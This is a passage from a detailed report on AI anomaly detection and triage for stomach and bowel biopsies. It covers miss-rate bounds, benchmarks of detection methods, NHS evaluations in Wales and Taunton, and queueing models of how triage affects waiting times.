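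The true miss rate could be higher, because the Berlin sample may by chance have included unusually few low-scoring anomalies. If a share *p* of all anomalies scores below the threshold, the chance that 100 test anomalies all score above it is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. For *p* = 3% this is about 5%, so the approximate 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 3%. The same reasoning gives the upper bounds for the other two thresholds.

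| Sensitivity on the test slides | Expected miss rate for new anomalies | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | 3% |
| 99% | 2% | 5% |
| 95% | 6% | 10% |

The bounds are looser for cancer, the diagnosis that matters most. Even if none of Berlin's 60 malignant stomach slides and 31 malignant colon slides scores below the threshold, the upper bounds on the miss rate are about 5% and 9%. The true rates are probably well below this, because cancers had the highest AUROC of any group. Lowering the bound to under 1% would take about 300 cancers without a miss, and lowering it to under 0.1% would take about 3,000.

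### If new cases differ from the test slides

All of these figures depend on new anomalies resembling those in the test set. Of the 200 anomalous slides, 126 came from routine work in 2020 and 2021, as the ordinary slides did. The other 74 came from archives going back to 2000. These archive slides added more rare diseases to the test but also changed the mix of anomalies.

The age of the slides could also have affected the scores. Dippel and colleagues note that a slide's appearance varies with how long it has been stored. If the detector scores old stain as unusual, archived tumours may have scored high partly because their slides were old, and the same tumours on fresh slides would score lower. The colour adjustment should reduce this effect, but comparing archived and recent slides with the same diagnosis would show whether any of it remains.

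The diagnoses came from clinical reports. If the original pathologist mistook a rare lymphoma for gastritis, the slide would count as ordinary and a low score would count as correct. The test therefore can't measure how well the detector finds anomalies that pathologists missed, which are the ones where a second opinion would help most.

A threshold may also stop working at another laboratory even when the scores still rank biopsies well. If a new scanner lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but more anomalies would fall below the old threshold. Dippel and colleagues report only AUROCs for Munich, so their strong stomach result there does not establish that the Berlin threshold would be safe.

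Bilal and colleagues found that the share of normal slides their classifier could set aside at 99% sensitivity varied widely between laboratories. The share was 56% at the hospital where they developed the classifier, CAIMAN, and 56%, 45% and 26% at three other sites. Each figure uses a threshold that reaches 99% sensitivity on that site's slides. A laboratory that copied the development hospital's threshold could miss more disease than it expected or save less work.

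### A common finding still needs a name

A slide below the threshold is "not anomalous", which is different from "normal". Only 230 of the 961 ordinary stomach slides in Berlin, or 24%, show normal tissue. If the 326 stomach biopsies set aside at 100% sensitivity had the same mix, they would break down roughly as follows:

| Finding | Biopsies |
| --- | --- |
| Chronic gastritis | 109 |
| Normal tissue | 78 |
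| Chemical gastritis | 72 |
| Bacterial gastritis | 38 |
| Acute and chronic gastritis | 22 |
| Autoimmune gastritis | 6 |

(The total is one short because of rounding, and normal tissue may in fact score lower than gastritis and so make up more of the group.)

Reporting only "nothing unusual" would leave the 38 patients with bacterial gastritis untreated. Nearly a third of the ordinary colon slides show low-grade adenomas. These polyps can progress to cancer, and finding one affects when the patient should have another colonoscopy. The developers intended the detector to give these adenomas low scores, but a low score does not diagnose them.

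The anomaly detector does not name the finding, so a person or another model has to. Dippel and colleagues suggest adding a supervised classifier for the common diagnoses, with the anomaly detector flagging diseases that the classifier was never trained to recognise. This is sensible because developers can collect plenty of labelled examples of gastritis and adenomas. But they present it as a future step, and the set-aside percentages do not include the classifier's errors. If the classifier named the right finding 95% of the time, about 16 of the 326 patients would receive a wrong report even if the detector had missed nothing.

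IGUANA and CAIMAN avoid this problem because their developers count every kind of disease as abnormal. A low score from either means the biopsy looks normal, and the laboratory could issue a standard report. However, fewer biopsies would qualify. Graham and colleagues put the share of normal colon biopsies at about one-third, whereas common findings make up about 90% of biopsies in Dippel and colleagues' data. These classifiers also miss some disease. IGUANA missed 46% of slides with collagenous colitis and 29% with lymphocytic colitis, a related condition, and had trouble with mild inflammation.

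### "Automatically diagnosed" or "confirmed by pathologists"

Dippel and colleagues conclude that up to a third of biopsies with common findings could already be diagnosed automatically "without the risk" of missing rarer and potentially severe diseases. In BIFOLD's statement, Klauschen similarly estimates that AI can automatically diagnose about a quarter to a third of cases, including some with disease. Outside his quotation, the statement adds that pathologists still need to confirm the diseases identified. Another English version, from the medical faculty of Ludwig Maximilian University, says they must confirm all findings.

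The first version is compatible with rule-out. Pathologists would confirm the diseases in flagged biopsies, and the software would report the rest. This fits the preprint's argument that pathologists must still check every slide because a rare disease might be present.

Under the stricter version, the software could only draft the report, and a pathologist would have to look at the slide before signing the report. This would still save time if checking a draft is quicker than writing a report from scratch, but would not remove a third of the workload. A figure caption that BIFOLD reproduces from the published paper is consistent with either version, depending on the time frame, since it describes support for pathologists now and possible automated workflows later.

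The evidence favours keeping the pathologist for now. The figure of "up to a third" matches the stomach result but not the colon result. If the two organs contributed equal numbers of biopsies, the thresholds for 100% sensitivity would set aside about 18% of all biopsies, or 26% after excluding the two colon conditions, so even the low end of Klauschen's range depends on that exclusion. Some risk also remains, since the expected miss rate is 1%, with an upper bound of 3%.

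### How many misses are acceptable

No human reader could meet a requirement of zero misses either. Graham and colleagues consider 99% sensitivity a reasonable target because the reference diagnoses come from pathologists, who make mistakes, and because UK guidance on breast biopsy screening sets the same expectation. *Subspecialty-Specific Foundation Model for Intelligent Gastrointestinal Pathology* (2025) calls for near-perfect sensitivity in early cancer screening, with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

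Bilal and colleagues' error analysis lends some support to the 99% target. At that setting, CAIMAN missed 22 of 2,294 abnormal slides, but three pathologists re-examined the 22 and judged 16 to be normal. This review probably overstates the software's accuracy slightly, because the pathologists re-examined slides on which its result differed from the original report. They would not have caught a diseased slide that both the software and the report had classed as normal.

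One of the 22 missed slides showed cancer. CAIMAN had picked out the abnormal area, but it covered only two image patches, and averaging over the whole slide diluted their scores. Averaging only the top 10% of patches, as Dippel and colleagues do, makes such a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The fairest way to judge rule-out is to compare it with what a pathologist would have found in the same low-scoring biopsies. Some anomalies in these biopsies look so ordinary that a tired pathologist would miss them too, and the time saved could go to difficult cases, so rule-out might reduce missed diagnoses overall. To test this, pathologists would have to read the low-scoring biopsies without seeing the score, and a separate expert panel would have to establish the correct diagnoses.

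### The precedent in cervical screening

Laboratories have used automated rule-out on cervical smears, which are samples of loose cells. According to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*, the US Food and Drug Administration first approved the AutoPap system for rechecking smears that staff had already read, then approved it as a primary screener in 1998. Under an approval text reproduced by PubAnnotation, the system may mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. It must also send at least 15% for a second manual review, so some of the saved effort goes to the slides most likely to contain disease.

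That approval was based on a much larger study than the Berlin test. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a prospective study of slides from five laboratories and more than 25,000 patients, in which AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms compared with practice at the time.

*MAVARIC* (2011), a British randomised trial of automation-assisted cervical screening, found significantly lower sensitivity than with manual reading and no justification for introducing the technology. The trial examined "no further review" separately, and the NHS screening programme did approve that function. LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples* reports that the function could clear up to 25% of samples without human examination.

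In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a more recent study of 0.7 million women, cytologists (specialists who read cell samples) confirmed more than 99% of the AI's normal classifications. This figure is a kind of NPV, so it is high partly because most women in a screening programme have normal smears.

Rule-out is also less risky in cervical screening, where the software looks for one family of changes and a woman whose smear is misread will usually be invited for another test within a few years. A stomach biopsy could show any of dozens of rare diseases, and a patient with a reassuring report may not have another endoscopy. These systems therefore show that health services can accept rule-out after large trials, but they provide little evidence about how safe it would be with an anomaly score.

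Laboratories could limit the risk by using information that isn't in the image. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit*, a study of 6,245 biopsies from the first part of the small intestine, looked for words on request forms that should exclude a biopsy from automated diagnosis. For colon biopsies, "chronic watery diarrhoea" would be an obvious choice, because it could send cases of collagenous colitis to a pathologist whatever their score.

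Pathologists could also check a random sample of the biopsies set aside, though this would reveal problems slowly. Suppose a laboratory handles 10,000 stomach biopsies a year, 1,000 of them anomalous, and uses the strictest Berlin threshold. It would set aside about 3,270 biopsies, including about ten anomalies at the expected miss rate of 1%. If pathologists read a tenth of the biopsies set aside, they would find about one missed anomaly a year, and they would need several years to tell a 1% miss rate from a 2% one.

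## Later tests of anomaly detection on pathology slides

The Berlin and Munich detector works on stomach and colon biopsies. Researchers have since tried anomaly detection on lymph nodes, kidneys, lungs and brain tumours, mostly with other methods. In these tests too, the newest methods usually give high scores to large tumours that look clearly different from ordinary tissue. Small metastases and rare cancers that resemble common ones are still hard to find.

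### Twenty-three methods on the same images

Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images*, compared 23 methods, each trained on normal images only. Their June preprint, *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology*, gives the full results. The real tissue included lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, colon biopsies from 16 people with Crohn's disease and 53 healthy people, and glomeruli (the kidney's filters) from mice. The researchers also drew artificial shapes onto normal tissue, so that they knew exactly what made an image abnormal, and added photographs of hazelnuts and tiles, some with defects.

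| Images | Anomaly | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazelnuts and tiles | Defects | 88.8% |
| Colon, large patches | Crohn's disease | 76.7% |
| Colon, small patches | Crohn's disease | 64.0% |
| Mouse glomeruli, small patches | Diseased glomeruli | 65.0% |
| Mouse glomeruli, large patches | Diseased glomeruli | 61.1% |
| Lymph nodes | Metastases | 55.5% |

The most successful family of methods, which averaged 69.2%, measures how far an image's features lie from those of normal images, as the distance method in Berlin does. Distillation methods, which train one network to copy another on normal images and use their disagreement as the score, averaged 60.0%. Reconstruction methods came last at 56.4%, in line with the poor autoencoder results in Berlin.

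No method did best everywhere. DFM reached 99.5% on large colon patches but 51.5%, or about chance, on lymph nodes. PANDA did best overall on real tissue, with 88.2%, including 94.3% on lymph nodes. It fine-tunes a pretrained network so that the features of normal images lie close together. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* uses the same kind of fine-tuning in one variant of its distance method.

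The tests on artificial shapes help explain some of the failures. When the anomaly was a small cross in place of a small circle, the average AUROC was 80.2% on small patches and 53.8% on large ones, because shrinking a large patch to fit the network blurs the detail. Large patches worked better when the anomaly was a change in how densely the shapes were packed, but the results depended on the direction of the change. On large patches, the methods averaged 79.2% when dense images were normal and sparse ones abnormal, but only 55.1% the other way round. FastFlow fell from 100% to 3%, which means it almost always gave the normal, sparse images higher anomaly scores than the abnormal, dense ones. Real tissue is more complicated, but a detector that finds missing glands may similarly overlook tissue crowded with extra cells.

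The benchmark probably understates what a well-tuned detector can do. The researchers used default settings throughout, apparently with networks pretrained on everyday photographs. In Berlin, switching from such a network to one pretrained on pathology slides greatly improved the results.

In another respect, the best figures overstate how well these methods would work for a laboratory looking for diseases it has no examples of. The family averages and PANDA's results come from stopping training at the point that worked best on a validation set containing abnormal images, which such a laboratory can't do. A method called IGD scored 92.7% on lymph nodes when training was stopped this way, but 34.8% when it ran to the end.

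### Comparing patches with written descriptions

*Normal and Abnormal Pathology Knowledge-Augmented Vision-Language Model for Anomaly Detection in Pathology* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ano-NAViLa, a detector for lymph nodes that uses written descriptions of tissue. It relies on CONCH, a foundation model (a large pretrained network) trained on 1.17 million pathology images with captions. CONCH converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, which are similar when an image and a phrase match.

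The researchers collected 92 terms for normal lymph nodes, such as "small dormant lymphocytes", and 48 for abnormal ones, such as buds of tumour growing out of small tubes. A pathologist selected and checked them. The software scores a patch in three steps:

1. It compares the patch with every term and gives the closest matches more weight.
2. A small trained network combines the patch with the weighted terms into two summaries, *h*ₙ for the normal terms and *h*ₐ for the abnormal ones.
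3. It compares each summary with the average summary for normal patches, *c*ₙ or *c*ₐ, and adds the two differences: score = [1 − cos(*h*ₙ, *c*ₙ)] + [1 − cos(*h*ₐ, *c*ₐ)].

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a patch scores 0 if it relates to the terms exactly as the average normal patch does. Song and colleagues trained the small network only on normal slides. In principle, a patch can therefore score high without resembling any of the 48 abnormal terms.

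One anomaly detector was trained on 643 normal slides of lymph nodes from around the stomach and tested on 58 normal slides and 57 with metastases. Its AUROC was 96.8% for patches. For slides, it was 99.7% when the highest patch score served as the slide score, and 98.9% when the mean of the top 1% of patch scores was used instead. STFPM, the next best of the eight detectors compared, had an AUROC of about 98% for slides.

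The gap was much wider on 129 slides of breast cancer patients' lymph nodes from other hospitals. Using the highest patch score, Ano-NAViLa reached an AUROC of 85.9% and STFPM 71.6%. Ano-NAViLa reached 98.6% on the 22 slides with metastases at least 2 millimetres across, which implies about 76% on the other 27 slides with metastases. When each slide is scored by the mean of its top 1% of patches, the same calculation gives about 60%, not far above chance. Averaging even 1% of the patches can dilute the signal from a small metastasis, and the Berlin detector averages 10%.

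The written terms helped most at the new hospitals. With the highest patch score, adding both sets of terms to the image features raised the AUROC from 78.6% to 85.9% on the breast lymph nodes, but only from 99.0% to 99.7% on the stomach ones. With the top 1%, however, the terms slightly lowered the breast result. On the heatmaps, Ano-NAViLa coloured most of each metastasis, while some competitors coloured mainly its edges and the edges of normal tissue.

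The terms also make this an easier test of anomaly detection, because they came mostly from the literature on lymph node metastases, the only anomaly included. It is unknown how the detector would score a lymphoma, which may not fit any of the terms. Stomach biopsies would need new lists, and Song and colleagues have not yet developed a way to write them automatically.

### Guarding a supervised classifier

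An anomaly score can also flag a slide that differs from those a supervised classifier was trained on, which is usually called out-of-distribution detection. The laboratory would then ignore the classifier's answer and leave the slide to a pathologist. This could, for example, stop a stomach classifier from reporting a melanoma as gastritis.

Early attempts mostly used the classifier's own uncertainty. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens trained networks to tell normal lymph nodes from breast cancer metastases, then tested them on lymphoma. Their best design had several output branches and used the uncertainty across the branches' outputs as the warning signal. It separated lymphoma from familiar tissue with an AUROC of 91.7%, against 86.8% for a group of separate networks.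 *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* reports that the best model in a 2023 follow-up on one type of lymphoma reached only 81%.

In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier that separates two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma (which typically forms glands) and squamous cell carcinoma. It analyses each patch of a slide 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and widely varying answers indicate uncertainty. The researchers ran it on 4,015 slides of tumours from other organs that were neither type. It confidently misclassified 21.5% of them, labelling 412 as squamous cell carcinoma and 450 as adenocarcinoma.

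The classifier gave a confident answer even more often for adenocarcinomas from other organs, such as the breast and colon (59.4% of 2,456 slides). Dolezal and colleagues count this as a success, because 95.2% of those answers named the right cell type. But a laboratory using the classifier on lung biopsies could mistake a tumour that had spread from the breast for lung cancer. Whether such slides fall outside the classifier's scope therefore depends on whether the laboratory needs to identify the cell type or the organ where the cancer began.

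*Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024) found that no detector was best at everything. Detectors that used a network's internal features were better at spotting unfamiliar kinds of tissue, while those that worked close to the classifier's final output were better at warning of misclassification when the images' appearance had changed.

### A detector without a training step

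Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, present a detector called ZIO that needs no training of its own. It screens slides for a classifier of the same two lung cancers, using only the cancers' names and one example slide of each. In the main version, a foundation model called TITAN converts each cancer's example slide into a list of numbers and converts phrases containing the cancer's name into a second list. ZIO averages the two lists to get a reference point for that cancer. It then measures how similar a new slide is to each reference point and flags the slide if the higher of the two similarities is low.

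The researchers used more than 14,700 slides from five public collections. In the table, "missed" is the share of foreign slides that ZIO accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of slides of the two lung cancers. Ranges cover different collections or groups of conditions.

| Slides outside the classifier's scope | AUROC | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slides with IHC stains | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
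| Glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 98.9–99.1% | 4–5% |
| Colon cancer | 96.7–98.8% | 6–22% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 96.6–97.2% | 17–19% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1–95.7% | 23–27% |
| Skin melanoma | 94.5% | 34% |
| Non-cancerous lung conditions | 97.3–97.6% | not reported |
| Rare lung cancers | 87.0% | not reported |

These results look like real progress since 2022. ZIO accepted 6% to 27% of the breast, colon and pancreatic cancers, whereas Dolezal and colleagues' classifier made high-confidence predictions on 59.4% of adenocarcinomas from other organs. The slides and thresholds differ, but the gap is large. Even so, ZIO accepted a third of the melanomas as lung cancer, despite an AUROC of 94.5% for melanoma.

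Differences between laboratories could have helped ZIO, because many of the foreign slides came from different collections than the lung cancers. This seems to have mattered little for breast cancer, where the AUROC was 95.1% within the same collection and about 95.5% in two others. The same comparison can't be made for the non-cancerous lung conditions, which all came from a different collection.

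ZIO also beat 40 other methods, including outlier exposure, which reached 69.4% on the rare lung cancers. But that version of outlier exposure used only kidney cancer slides from another collection as outliers, a much narrower set than the Berlin detector used. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether ZIO would beat the Berlin detector on biopsies.

In another test, the familiar slides showed seven rare brain tumours and the foreign ones 118 other types, and the AUROC was 92.6%. A version of ZIO that works patch by patch reached only 74.9%. Kahya and colleagues suggest this may be because single patches lack the wider tissue context. The patch version's results can also depend heavily on the example slide. For colon cancers in one collection, its AUROC averaged 81.2% over 30 random choices of example slide, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. Using 50 example slides per lung cancer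 raised the average to 85.0% and cut the standard deviation to 2.6 points.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) describes another safeguard, TRUECAM, which also filters out uninformative areas such as badly stained tissue. VUMC says the researchers added it to a standard lung cancer classifier and four foundation models, and tested it partly on a sequence of real-world images from a hospital in Hong Kong. Such a sequence is closer to a working queue than slides picked from research collections are.

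### Ranking one patient's slides

Foundation models can also sort the slides from a single patient. Cancer surgery often produces dozens of slides, and a pathologist needs roughly 30 to 90 seconds per slide to find those with the most tumour. In *Morphology signal in whole slide image foundation models can automatically triage slides*, Sinha, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used CONCH and TITAN to compare slides with descriptions of tumour, lymphocytes and other tissue, then ranked the slides by tumour content.

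For 199 patients with head and neck cancer, each with about 20 lymph node slides, the top-ranked slide always came from a tissue block that contained a metastasis. A randomly picked slide would have come from such a block about one time in five. Ranking was harder for ovarian cancer, which was tested in 35 patients with about 30 slides each. Every patient had at least one marked tumour slide in the top six with TITAN and in the top seven with CONCH. The slide with the most tumour was among the top seven for only 85% of patients.

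Sinha and colleagues mainly want to select slides for training other models. Their method looks for a named disease in patients already known to have it, so it provides little evidence about finding an unexpected cancer in a queue of ordinary biopsies. The method could still save a pathologist time on a large surgical case.

### How the test slides differ from a laboratory's queue

These test sets contain a far higher proportion of abnormal slides than a laboratory would see. In the brain tumour test, there were 2,132 foreign slides and 652 familiar ones. ZIO missed 28% of the foreign slides at a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of the familiar ones, so about 98% of its flags were correct. If only 50 of 1,000 slides were foreign, the same rates would give about 36 correct flags and 48 false ones.

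Kahya and colleagues note that their cancer slides usually come from the tumour itself and include little or no healthy tissue. But a biopsy may contain only a few malignant cells, and a single list of numbers for the whole slide could easily fail to capture them.

These tests also cover a narrower range of diseases than the Berlin biopsies. The 23-method benchmark has one kind of anomaly for each real tissue, and Ano-NAViLa's test has only metastases. The test with 118 brain tumour types is far more varied, but it includes no infections or inflammation. Unlike the Berlin biopsies, none of these tests compares normal tissue and common diseases with a broad mix of tumours, inflammation and other rare findings.

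These studies also didn't measure how pathologists diagnose cases when they can see the scores or heatmaps. For Ano-NAViLa, a pathologist confirmed that the terms matched to high-scoring patches suited the tissue, but this doesn't show whether the terms would improve a diagnosis. They might even make a false alarm harder to dismiss, because a description of tumour buds suggests a diagnosis, unlike a plain anomaly score.

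## AI triage of stomach and bowel biopsies in NHS laboratories

Two projects in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) have tried AI triage on routine stomach and bowel biopsies. Both used supervised classifiers, so neither tested an anomaly detector. In Wales, a commercial classifier analysed stomach biopsies that pathologists had already reported. In Taunton, in south-west England, hospital staff built their own classifier for large bowel biopsies and used it to reorder a real backlog.

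### The Welsh evaluation

Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, evaluated Ibex Gastric, a product of the Israeli company Ibex Medical Analytics. Its training set consisted of 1.7 million patches from 4,273 slides, which 31 pathologists at 12 laboratories had labelled. The software checks the scan for blur, sorts the tissue into 34 groups, draws heatmaps and calculates a score for each condition. If a score passes a threshold, the case gets an alert. In Wales the alerts covered:

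- cancer, meaning carcinoma, high-grade dysplasia and high-grade lymphoma;
- precursors of cancer, meaning low-grade dysplasia, adenoma and intestinal metaplasia (intestinal-type lining in the stomach);
- neuroendocrine tumours and low-grade lymphoma.

The researchers set the thresholds on 150 separate cases, favouring sensitivity, and then left them alone.

In normal use, the software runs before anyone reads the slide. Pathologists can then sort their worklist by the severity of the AI findings and view the heatmap when they open a case. Health Technology Wales' *AI-assisted pathology to triage suspected gastric cancer biopsies* (2025), a briefing from the body that assesses health technologies for Wales, describes this workflow as the project's plan. The project planned to measure turnaround time and pathologists' time saved, and to survey pathologists on their satisfaction.

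In the published evaluation, pathologists reported every case on screen without the AI, and the researchers compared its output with the reports only afterwards. The original diagnosis stood if the two agreed, and when they disagreed, at least two expert pathologists discussed the case, knowing what the AI had found. The researchers simulated the triage by working out afterwards which cases the software would have moved forward. The paper gives no figures for time saved or satisfaction.

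Staff from three health boards, the regional bodies that run the NHS in Wales, carried out the work with Ibex. At least five of the paper's 13 authors work for the company. The project was part of the Cancer Challenge, a public funding scheme. The Welsh Government and Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy funded the scheme, and Ibex was one of five companies that shared £1 million from it (Welsh Government, 2025).

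Between March and June 2025, the boards uploaded 982 consecutive cases. The researchers excluded 134 because the tissue was not gastric, leaving 848. Hospitals had already marked each case urgent or routine, based on the endoscopy and clinical notes.

| Health board | Urgent cases | Routine cases | Cancers | False cancer alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betsi Cadwaladr | 220 | 260 | 13 | 7 |
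| Hywel Dda | 80 | 35 | 14 | 6 |
| Swansea Bay | 187 | 66 | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 487 | 361 | 40 | 23 |

The software flagged all 40 cancers, a sensitivity of 100%, with a specificity of 97.2%. Because there were only 40 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 91.2%, so the true miss rate could be as high as 8.8%. More than a third of the cancer alerts were false. The software also flagged all 12 cases of low-grade dysplasia or adenoma, with 17 false alerts. For metaplasia, it flagged 93 of 98 cases, with 11 false alerts.

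Aslam and colleagues report an overall false alarm rate of 4.6%, or 39 of all 848 cases. Roughly one in five flagged cases was a false alarm.

The perfect score for cancer leaves out low-grade lymphoma, which the researchers put in a separate category. One of the four low-grade lymphomas, a recurrence of an earlier tumour, did not trigger the lymphoma alert, but it got a high score for carcinoma and the heatmap highlighted the right area. This score appears in the paper's results section as a "structural anomaly score", which suggests an anomaly detector produced it, but it is clear from the discussion that it was the carcinoma score. The classifier had detected the tumour but misclassified it as carcinoma. That can be good enough for triage, since the case still moves forward, but a laboratory can't rely on the same thing happening with other unfamiliar tumours.

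### The cancer reported as a benign ulcer

One of the 40 cancers was found only because of the software. A pathologist had signed out a routine case as a benign stomach ulcer. The software gave the slide a high probability of malignancy and marked the suspicious area on the heatmap, so the clinical lead at the site reviewed the slide. IHC for cytokeratin, a protein found in the cells of linings and glands, showed such cells infiltrating the tissue, and the diagnosis changed to adenocarcinoma. The comparison also found seven cases of intestinal metaplasia that were missing from the original reports.

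This supports using the software as a second reader, not for triage. Had pathologists reviewed every case in which the software suspected cancer and they had not, they would have re-examined 24 cases to find one cancer. That seems a reasonable amount of extra work, although a single case is little evidence of how often the software would catch a missed cancer elsewhere.

As in the CAIMAN test, a cancer that both the software and the pathologist missed would have counted as a correct negative. The experts who settled the disagreements also knew the software's result, which may have influenced them in borderline cases.

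### How much sooner would the routine cancers have been read?

Six of the 40 cancers, including the supposed ulcer, were in the routine pathway. Median turnaround there was 14 to 26 working days, depending on the board. In the simulation, the software flagged all six on "Day 1" of the reading queue.

The turnaround times run from the taking of the biopsy to the signed report, so they include tissue processing before there is a scan to analyse and any extra stains afterwards. This makes the contrast between 26 days and one day misleading. A better guide is the difference between routine and urgent cases at the same board. The median times for routine and urgent cases were 26 and 13.5 working days at Betsi Cadwaladr, 24 and 15 at Swansea Bay, and 14 and 9 at Hywel Dda. Moving a cancer from the routine to the urgent pathway might therefore save 5 to 12.5 working days, which is still worthwhile.

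The software would also have moved other cases forward. In the routine pathway, it correctly flagged the six cancers and 45 other findings, mostly metaplasia, and raised 15 false alarms, for a total of about 66 of 361 cases (18%). Metaplasia calls for monitoring, so reporting it a few days earlier or later makes little difference to the patient. If a laboratory treated all alerts alike, some cancers would wait behind metaplasia cases. The product can sort alerts by severity, which avoids this.

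### A live queue in Taunton

Musgrove Park Hospital in Taunton used AI to change the order in which pathologists read large bowel biopsies. *Artificial intelligence-based triage of large bowel biopsies can improve workflow* (Mayall, Goodhead and colleagues, 2023) describes two periods in 2022 when staff leave had created a backlog of several days. Odd-numbered cases went through the AI, while even-numbered cases stayed in the usual queue.

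The classifier labels each patch of the slide at low magnification, using ten categories such as adenoma, inflammation and normal large bowel. It discards labels with a probability below 75%, then gives the case the most serious label left. A single patch labelled adenocarcinoma is therefore enough to send a case to the front of the queue. Normal tissue can't dilute the effect of a small tumour, as it can in the Berlin detector's slide score, but one mislabelled patch can cause a false alarm.

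At Taunton, cases that the AI labelled adenocarcinoma, adenoma or inflammation went first. The laboratory combined this triage with a concurrent read, in which the pathologist reported each case with the AI's patch labels on a second monitor and could correct a wrong label in about five seconds. The corrected patches joined the training set, and the team retrained the classifier every few weeks.

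For neoplasia (adenoma or adenocarcinoma), the classifier had a sensitivity of 97.6%, which is consistent with one missed case in 41, and a specificity of 93.0%. Both figures may be too high, because the pathologists whose diagnoses served as the correct answers had seen the AI's labels and may have been swayed by them. The results also provide very little evidence about cancer, as the AI group included only one adenocarcinoma. Most bowel cancers are obvious at endoscopy, so they never join the backlog.

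The table gives the average time from scan to signed report.

| Diagnosis | Usual queue | AI triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adenoma or adenocarcinoma | 5.8 days (47 cases) | 2.7 days (41 cases) |
| Inflammation | 6.0 days (17) | 3.2 days (18) |
| Hyperplastic polyp or sessile serrated lesion | 5.0 days (13) | 4.3 days (10) |
| Normal bowel | 5.3 days (26) | 4.6 days (46) |

The differences for neoplasia and inflammation are statistically significant, and the other two are not. Oddly, no group waited longer in the AI pathway, and the average wait across all diagnoses was 3.7 days with AI and 5.6 days without. Reordering a queue can't shorten the average wait by itself, because every case that moves forward pushes others back. Most likely, odd-numbered cases overtook even-numbered ones that were waiting for the same pathologists. If so, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. If every case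 were triaged, the wait for adenomas would probably fall by less than three days, and normal biopsies would wait longer than before.

Mayall and colleagues expect little change in the average turnaround time across all cases, and none in the pathologists' workload. They say the method helps only when there is a backlog. The project cost £14,800 plus staff time, and connecting the AI to the laboratory's other systems took more effort than building it. Two of the paper's authors are directors and shareholders of an IT company that the hospital's NHS trust partly owns.

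The laboratory later repeated the odd-and-even design with 642 cases from the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. In the *Journal of Clinical Pathology* in 2026, Mayall, Mayall and Bodger reported that coeliac disease cases took 6 days with AI triage and 10 without, but tumour cases were no faster. Sensitivity for adenocarcinoma was 50%. Carcinomas made up 0.45% of the biopsies in *Duodenal Biopsy Audit*, so at a similar rate, 50% sensitivity would mean the classifier missed one cancer out of two.

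### What triage costs the cancer it misses

Suppose 100 biopsies are waiting, 10 of them cancers, and the pathologists read 20 a day. If they read them in order of arrival, the average wait is 2.5 days. Suppose instead that the AI flags nine of the cancers and nine biopsies without cancer, and the pathologists read these 18 first. They finish them in 0.9 days, so a flagged biopsy waits about half a day on average. They read the other 82 between day 0.9 and day 5, so those wait about 3 days on average.

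| Cases | Number | Average wait without triage | Average wait with triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged cancers | 9 | 2.5 days | 0.45 days |
| Missed cancer | 1 | 2.5 days | 2.95 days |
| False alarms | 9 | 2.5 days | 0.45 days |
| Other unflagged cases | 81 | 2.5 days | 2.95 days |
| All cases | 100 | 2.5 days | 2.5 days |

The ten cancers wait 0.7 days on average, a large improvement, but the missed one waits almost half a day longer than it would have without triage. In general, if *N* cases are waiting, the software flags *f* of them and the laboratory reads *r* a day, flagged cases wait *f*/2*r* days on average and the others wait (*N* + *f*)/2*r*. Triage therefore delays a missed cancer by *f*/2*r* days on average, and every extra flag, true or false, adds to that delay.

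New biopsies also keep arriving, and flagged ones overtake those already waiting. Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration have modelled this for radiology, where triage software is more common. They found that triage helps most in busy, short-staffed departments (*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, 2023).

A textbook queue shows why. Assume one pathologist, random arrivals and reading times that vary around the same average *t* for all cases. Let *ρ* be the workload as a share of capacity and *ρ*₊ the part of it that comes from flagged cases. If the pathologist always finishes the case in hand, the average waits are:

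- without triage, *ρt*/(1 − *ρ*);
- for flagged cases, *ρt*/(1 − *ρ*₊);
- for unflagged cases, *ρt*/[(1 − *ρ*₊)(1 − *ρ*)].

In a laboratory that can handle 20 cases a day, the average wait without triage is 0.95 days at 95% of capacity. If triage flags 18% of cases, it cuts the average wait to 0.06 days for those cases and raises it to 1.15 days for the rest. At 50% of capacity, the average wait without triage is only 0.05 days, so triage can barely shorten it. This fits Taunton's experience that triage is useful only when there is a backlog.

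Triage software can delay the diagnosis of a disease it doesn't look for, just as it can delay the diagnosis of a cancer it misses. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations of brain scans that triage for some urgent conditions could substantially delay others that no software was targeting. A melanoma in the stomach could be delayed in the same way if the classifier sorting the queue had no alert for melanoma, unless it mistook the melanoma for a carcinoma.

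### Taking samples out of the queue

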